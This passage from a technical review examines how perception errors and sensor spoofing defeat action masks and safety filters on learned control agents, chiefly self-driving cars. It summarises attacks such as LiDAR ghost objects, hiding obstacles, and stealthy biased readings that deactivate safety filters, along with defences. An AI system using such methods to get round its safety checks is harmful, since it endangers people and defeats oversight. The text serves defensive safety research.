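| All estimates within the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Considering all the estimates reduced failures compared with relying on one, but in the obstacle task it also lowered the share of runs completed safely from 32% to 14%. The results also overstate how well the threshold shields perform, because the table shows each at whichever of nine values of β gave the fewest failures in 200 runs. In the taxiing task, the last shield failed in 34% of runs at the stricter threshold of 0.95, so luck may account for part of its advantage.

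How much this matters depends on what happens when the agent gets stuck. An airplane on a taxiway can stop and wait for help, but one in the air can't. The choice of shield hardly matters when a single reading almost identifies the state. In a pole-balancing task of this kind, the agent completed 97% to 99% of runs whichever shield it used.

### Errors that last

Suppose a car's sensor takes ten readings per second and misses an obstacle in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that ten readings in a row all miss it is one in ten billion. But if rain or glare causes the misses, they may cluster, and the car may fail to detect the obstacle for whole seconds at the same 10% rate. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 meters during one missed reading and 20 meters during ten in a row.

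Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that in fast-changing surroundings, losing track of an object for a long time may matter more than the average error. To study this, they designed a simulation using Apollo, an open-source driving system. The simulated car follows another vehicle toward a red light while that vehicle randomly disappears from the car's perception. The researchers can set how often the vehicle is visible separately from how long each disappearance lasts, two things that a single accuracy score would not distinguish.

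Even short gaps in perception can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulated highway tests in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The cars crashed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began an average of 0.6 seconds late. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a crash in which the Apollo driving system detected a pedestrian only 45% of the time over four seconds. Detection rose to 100% half a second before the collision, which was too late to stop.

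Lasting errors are worse than brief ones when the agent can recover from a brief mistake, as a braking car often can. They can be less dangerous when one wrong action is enough to cause an accident, such as pulling out in front of a truck. If each of ten such decisions has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 65%. If the errors always come together, so that either all ten decisions are wrong or none are, the chance is 10%.

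They also cause problems for methods that combine readings over time. Averaging ten readings reduces independent errors but leaves a constant error unchanged. In Scarbro and Mangal's two-state example, ten identical readings would raise the lowest estimate for state 1 from 0.4 to more than 0.99, assuming the state doesn't change. The calculation treats each reading as new evidence, but if fog produced all ten, they might provide no more evidence than one. The mask would then allow the action based on an estimate that is far too high.

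Measuring accuracy one image at a time doesn't reveal this problem. *The missing link* (2021), which explains how to argue that a car's perception is safe, therefore relates errors in single images to the sequences of errors that cause accidents. For example, a car that repeatedly gets an oncoming car's position wrong can misjudge that car's speed and make a dangerous left turn.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead measures how hard a car must brake because of a missed object, and how much it slows for objects that aren't there. In the braking example, stopping within 50 meters takes a deceleration of 4 m/s². If the sensor error delays braking by a second, the car needs 6.7 m/s², more than its brakes can provide.

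### When the policy and the mask share their perception

A mask can block unsafe actions that the policy selects, but a perception error that affects both can make both fail. If the policy and the mask both use the same mistaken distance reading of 65 meters, the policy may choose to hold speed and the mask will allow it.

Suppose the policy and the mask are each wrong about the situation 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. If they use the same sensor reading, both are wrong in one case in 100. Separate sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. If fog blinds both sensors 0.5% of the time, the policy and the mask will both be wrong at least that often.

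Yang and colleagues' design can use separate networks for the policy and the safety check, but both may take the same image as input. They can interpret a clear image differently, but neither can detect something the camera didn't capture. Scarbro and Mangal tested only agents and shields that used the same observations, so their results don't show how many of the failures separate perception would have prevented.

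*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) adds a simpler perception system to check the main one. The checker looks for errors relevant to a safe-distance rule, such as a position error of about 1 meter, which can place another car in the wrong lane. But the checker can detect only some of the main system's errors.

A mask that uses the same perception as the policy is still useful, because a policy can choose badly even when it perceives the situation correctly. But when the mask is faulty, even a policy that perceives the situation correctly may take an action the mask should have blocked, if it never learned to avoid such actions.

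### Is a mask easier to check than a policy?

A defender of masks can reply that engineers need to check only a few measurements instead of a whole policy. The braking mask needs the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle, and engineers can check both against precise measurements on a test track. A policy that turns camera images into actions is harder to test this way, because many situations have no single correct action. Pranger and Könighofer's safety models similarly keep only safety-relevant features.

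The mask also makes clear which sensor errors are dangerous. At a given speed, underestimating the distance to the obstacle only makes the car more cautious, so engineers can concentrate on how often the sensor overestimates the distance by more than the safety margin.

But a short list of measurements can leave out something important, such as speed in the car-racing example. The measurements may also come from a neural network that is as hard to check as the policy. Ruling out rare errors also takes a lot of testing. Engineers would need about 3 million independent readings without a dangerous overestimate to be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one in a million readings. Three million readings from a few days of driving would not be enough, because successive readings from the same drive often share the same weather, lighting and obstacles.

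## Deliberate deception of the sensors behind a mask

Engineers can measure how often a sensor is wrong in ordinary use, but an attacker chooses when it is wrong and by how much. A sensor that badly overestimates a distance once in a million readings may be good enough for a mask when no one is tampering with it. That error rate no longer applies if an attacker can cause the error at the worst moment. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of attacks on reinforcement learning that shields and similar methods need uncertainties that are known and easy to measure.

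Spoofing is deliberately making sensors report something that isn't there or miss something that is. Because a deployed mask depends on the perceived state, an attacker who controls what the sensors report can partly choose which actions the agent has. The control is only partial because the attacker has to find a false reading that produces the desired mask.

### Hiding a hazard and faking one

An attacker can hide a hazard so that the mask allows a dangerous action, or fake a hazard so that the mask blocks useful actions. In the braking example, the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s².

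| True situation | What the sensors report | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at 50 m | Empty road | Brake, hold, accelerate |
| Empty road | Obstacle at 45 m | Brake |

In the second row, the car has only 5 meters to spare, not enough to hold its speed for another second. If the ghost obstacle stays in place, the mask allows only braking until the car is down to 5 m/s. By then, the attacker has controlled the car's speed for three seconds. A ghost closer than 40 meters would leave the mask empty and trigger the fallback action.

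An attacker can rely on this effect because the mask is a hard rule. Suppose the policy has learned that an obstacle detected by only one sensor is usually false, and so gives holding speed a probability of 0.99. The mask still sets that probability to zero, however high the expected reward. The attacker only needs to know the rule, whereas if the agent were trained with penalties instead, they would have to guess how it weighs a possible collision against a delay.

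Hiding a hazard is less dependable, because the mask then only permits the dangerous action and the policy still has to choose it. A policy might brake anyway for other reasons, but one that uses the same false reading, or never learned to avoid the action, probably won't.

### Removing actions from the list

Researchers have published very little on attacks against action masks, and no experiment appears to have falsified sensor readings to change a mask. In the closest study, *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), the attacker edits the list of legal actions directly.

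The victims were agents that learned simple games by playing against themselves. A second learning program chose which legal action to remove at each of the victim's decisions, always leaving at least one. The victim had no information about the removal. The table shows the average result per hand for a deep Q-network in four versions of Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds.

| Cards in the deck | Nothing removed | Random removal | Targeted removal |
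|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 20 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 40 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

When actions were blocked mattered more than how many were blocked. In a separate test on the smallest deck, targeted and random removal each affected about 65 situations, but the victim lost 2.32 per hand with targeted removal and 1.03 with random removal. In a grid game where the victim had to reach a goal without being caught, always removing "up" made no difference because the victim took another route. Removing the most important move at each position lowered its score from 0.70 to −0.58.

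Further training didn't help. In Leduc poker, a trained Q-learning agent lost 0.58 per hand when the removals started and 2.65 per hand after it continued to learn under them, probably in part because its opponent was learning too. Practicing with randomly missing actions reduced the losses only modestly.

These results show how much harm an attacker can do just by blocking actions. They overstate the harm a sensor attacker could do, because Kujur's attacker could remove any action at any time. The study also didn't test the opposite attack, in which the mask allows an action it should block.

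### Falsified measurements and safety filters

Researchers have studied that opposite attack on safety filters. Filters and masks both use the estimated state to determine which actions to allow, so a false estimate should cause the same kind of error in both.

Many control programs have some protection against false data. They predict each measurement from the last estimate and raise an alarm if the reading is too far from the prediction. This protection is weak against small errors in the same direction, which can add up.

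Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and gets ten readings a second. The program accepts any reading within 0.5 meters of its prediction and uses it as the new estimate. If every reading is 0.5 meters longer than predicted, the estimate's error grows by 5 meters per second without setting off the alarm. A car that started 110 meters away is 50 meters from the obstacle after three seconds, but the estimate is 65 meters, so the mask allows the car to hold its speed.

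*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) demonstrated this kind of attack in simulation. An object moving along a line had to stay on one side of a limit while its controller constantly pushed it toward the other. False readings that stayed below the alarm threshold made the object seem safer than it was, and it crossed the limit while the program's estimate remained inside the safe region. Random false readings of the same size did not disable the safety filter, so the attack depended on the direction of the errors.

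That attacker knew a good deal about the filter, but in *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), the same researchers assumed one who knew neither the system's dynamics nor its safe region and learned what was needed from 100 seconds of recorded data. The target was a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 0.25 radians of upright. The pendulum also left its safe region, and the false readings differed from the predictions by no more than ordinary noise.

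Both attacks require access to the connection between the sensors and the controller, which is much more access than someone at the roadside would have. The researchers also point out that after the filter is misled, something must still produce an unsafe command. In their first simulation, the controller was set up to produce one.

### Small changes to what an agent observes

Some agents have no mask or filter and instead learn during training to respect a limit on safety violations. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked five such controllers in simulation by making small changes to their observations. The attacker couldn't inspect the controller or test inputs on it, but had 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior and could practice in a similar environment.

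The table shows the average number of time steps per episode in which the controller broke its safety rule under the largest changes tested. Episodes had up to 300 steps in the first four tasks and up to 1,001 in the last.

| Task | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a circular course | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car in a corridor | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| Drone on a circular course | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| Drone in a corridor | 0.00 | 256.14 |
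| Road driving | 0.01 | 11.93 |

In the driving task, the agent's reward fell only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7, so someone watching only its performance might not have noticed anything wrong. The controller's speed filter, which adjusted the policy's actions, didn't prevent the violations.

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by altering data inside its perception software, rather than by deceiving the camera itself. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random changes of the same size.

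These controllers had no action mask, so the study can't show whether a mask with separate sensors would have helped. Retraining the controllers gave mixed protection. One method cut violations on the car's circular course from 96.8 to 0.8 under a medium-strength attack, but methods of this type could also halve the reward an agent earned when not under attack.

### Ghost objects and vanishing cars

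Attackers can deceive a car's perception from outside the vehicle. Nassi and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected flat images of people and road signs in front of cars with driver-assistance systems. A Tesla slowed for a projected pedestrian, and an image shown on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second could also cause a reaction.

LiDAR measures distances directly, so a flat picture doesn't deceive it, but false laser signals can. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying false signals never produced an obstacle in the Apollo driving system, partly because a real car produces many more points, across a wider angle, than the false signals did. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) described a fake vehicle 5 to 8 meters ahead that could make a fast car brake hard in Apollo's simulator.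 Attack equipment produced about 140 false points in early work and can now produce thousands.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of attacks on moving vehicles. A false wall of about 1,000 points was enough to trigger emergency braking. A second attack erased real objects and could remove every point in a 20-degree sector, enough to hide a distant vehicle. The removal test with a complete driving system took place at night on a private road, with the vehicle moving at 5 km/h to avoid damage. It showed that the attack can work on a physical vehicle, but did not measure how often it would cause a crash in traffic.

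Better perception software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of attack, hiding real objects and inserting fake ones, to 195 recorded drives and tested nine object detectors on them. Detectors that scored higher on ordinary driving data tended to resist hiding attacks better but were more easily fooled by fake objects. The study traces this to the common practice of pasting recorded objects into other scenes for training, which may teach a detector to accept a car that doesn't fit its surroundings. Under attack, a mask that relies on such a detector would be less likely to wrongly allow an action but more likely to wrongly block one.

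A false detection only sometimes changes what the car does. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, a fake LiDAR object leads to braking if the system gives LiDAR priority over its other sensors and the object is close and persists for some time. The review also lists attacks that delay detection or distort the car's estimate of its own motion. Either could give a mask the wrong state without adding or removing any object.

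### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless Waymo and Cruise taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. This shows that people who know about a stopping rule can trigger it from outside without special equipment, though it does not show that the cars used reinforcement learning or an action mask.

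The cone on the hood was real, so the sensors weren't deceived, and defenses against false readings would not have helped. The rule was sensible, since a car with an unknown object on its hood probably shouldn't drive, but the protesters could trigger it whenever they liked.

*Not an Accident* (2026) describes a related weakness in humanoid robots. An attacker can exploit it without tampering with the sensors, by giving the robot extra goals that lead it into a position where its safety filter can't find any safe command. The paper argues that this will remain possible as long as filters check only the current state and not whether a safe command will exist later. A mask based on verified-safe actions does check this, so it should avoid such positions if its model is right.

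### Defenses and their assumptions

#### Independent sensors

Comparing several sensors helps if the attacker can deceive only some of them. Suppose at most one of two distance sensors is false, and the mask allows only actions that are safe under both readings. If one reads 50 meters and the other 65, the mask allows only braking, so an attacker would have to deceive both sensors to hide the obstacle. But the mask also allows only braking if one reads 45 meters and the other reports an empty road, so an attacker can fake an obstacle by deceiving one sensor.

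A third sensor makes it possible to identify a ghost obstacle. If two sensors report an empty road and at most one of the three is wrong, the one reporting an obstacle must be wrong. The designer shouldn't instead require both sensors of a pair to detect an obstacle, because an attacker could then hide a real one by deceiving either sensor.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a drone with eight measurements of its position and speed, of which at most one could be false. The program leaves out each measurement in turn and checks whether the other seven fit the drone's recent motion. It keeps every possible state that passes and looks for a command that is safe in all of them.

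The physical drone had to stay inside a square 6 meters wide. With an ordinary safety filter, three of the four kinds of false reading drove it outside, and the secure filter brought it back. However, the two sets of measurements were copies of one signal, and the researchers altered one copy in software. The test therefore supports the calculation but doesn't show that real sensors would fail independently, since the same false signal might corrupt the readings of three identical LiDARs.

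#### Plausibility checks over time

Real obstacles rarely appear suddenly, so a program could ignore a new object until the sensors have detected it for, say, half a second. This would filter out brief fake objects, but *ATLAS* simulates fake cars that last 3.2 seconds, a duration that existing equipment can sustain.

The car also travels 10 meters during that half second of waiting. If the obstacle at 45 meters is real, the car then has 35 meters left to brake, which is 5 too few, and hits it at about 7 m/s. Waiting is safe only when the obstacle is far enough away that the car can still stop afterward.

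Checks for sudden jumps also miss slow drift, so Arnström and Teixeira propose looking at the direction of the errors. Ordinary errors sometimes make the system look safer and sometimes less safe, while their attack always made it look safer. In their first simulation, a detector that averaged the direction over a quarter of a second could flag the attack after about 0.2 seconds and did not flag random false readings. An attacker who knew about this check could mix in some errors in the other direction, but the estimate would then drift more slowly.

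#### Limits on undetected errors

Engineers can also calculate how far an attacker could shift the estimate without setting off the alarm, and use that figure as the mask's safety margin. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) did this for a safety filter in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*. In their example, the estimation error could reach 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under an undetected attack. The attack drove the simulated system into an unsafe state when the margin was 1.22, but not when it was 19.37.

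A margin 16 times as large can make a filter or mask extremely restrictive. A more sensitive alarm would reduce the margin but cause more false alarms, although lowering the alarm threshold by a quarter caused few of them in many of the randomly generated systems tested. Even if the alarm tolerated almost no deviation, the calculated bound in the example above would still be about 5, because false readings also deprive the program of information about real disturbances.

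This approach works only for systems in which old errors fade by themselves. In the braking example, they don't fade, because each extra half meter stays in the distance estimate and the next one adds to it. With no trustworthy reading to correct the estimate, the error can grow without limit, so no fixed margin is large enough.

#### A separate detector and backup policy

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield with two learned parts. A detector checks whether the current state is likely to lead to a safety failure, and a backup policy takes over if it is. The researchers searched for small disturbances that made the original controller fail and trained the detector on the results.

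Across 20 simulated controllers for robots, vehicles and other systems, the shield prevented between 82.6% and 100% of the failures. That is useful when nobody has a model of the system, but it isn't a guarantee. The disturbances also changed the physical state, as a bump in the ground or turbulence around an aircraft would, and the shield received correct readings of the result. The study explicitly assumes that an attacker can't create an obstacle from nothing. A ghost obstacle gives the program the same input as an obstacle created from nothing, so the results don't show that the shield would handle spoofing.

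#### A fallback that is safe when the alarm is false

If the program can't distinguish a real obstacle from a fake one, it needs a response that is acceptable either way. Tan and colleagues' drone stops moving when no command is safe in every possible state. Stopping only delays a drone hovering in an empty area, but braking fully on a busy road could cause a collision.

Suppose the attacker's ghost appears at 45 meters and the mask, working as its designer intended, makes the car brake. Another car is following 12 meters behind, and both are traveling at 20 m/s. The second driver takes a second to react, and both cars brake at 5 m/s². The second driver would need a gap of 20 meters to avoid a collision. With 12, the second car hits the first about three seconds after the first starts to brake, with a speed difference of 5 m/s.

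Braking more gently would prevent this. At 2 m/s², the gap to the following car shrinks by less than 2 meters before its driver has matched the slower speed. But if the obstacle is real, the automated car hits it at almost 15 m/s. In this situation, neither way of braking is safe both when the obstacle is real and when it isn't.

A program could adjust its braking to the traffic behind, but then an attacker could also deceive the rear sensors. Driving more slowly helps more, because it shortens the stopping distance and leaves more time to check whether the obstacle is real. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 meters to stop, so with a ghost at 45 meters it could travel for more than three seconds before it had to brake, compared with a quarter of a second at 20 m/s.
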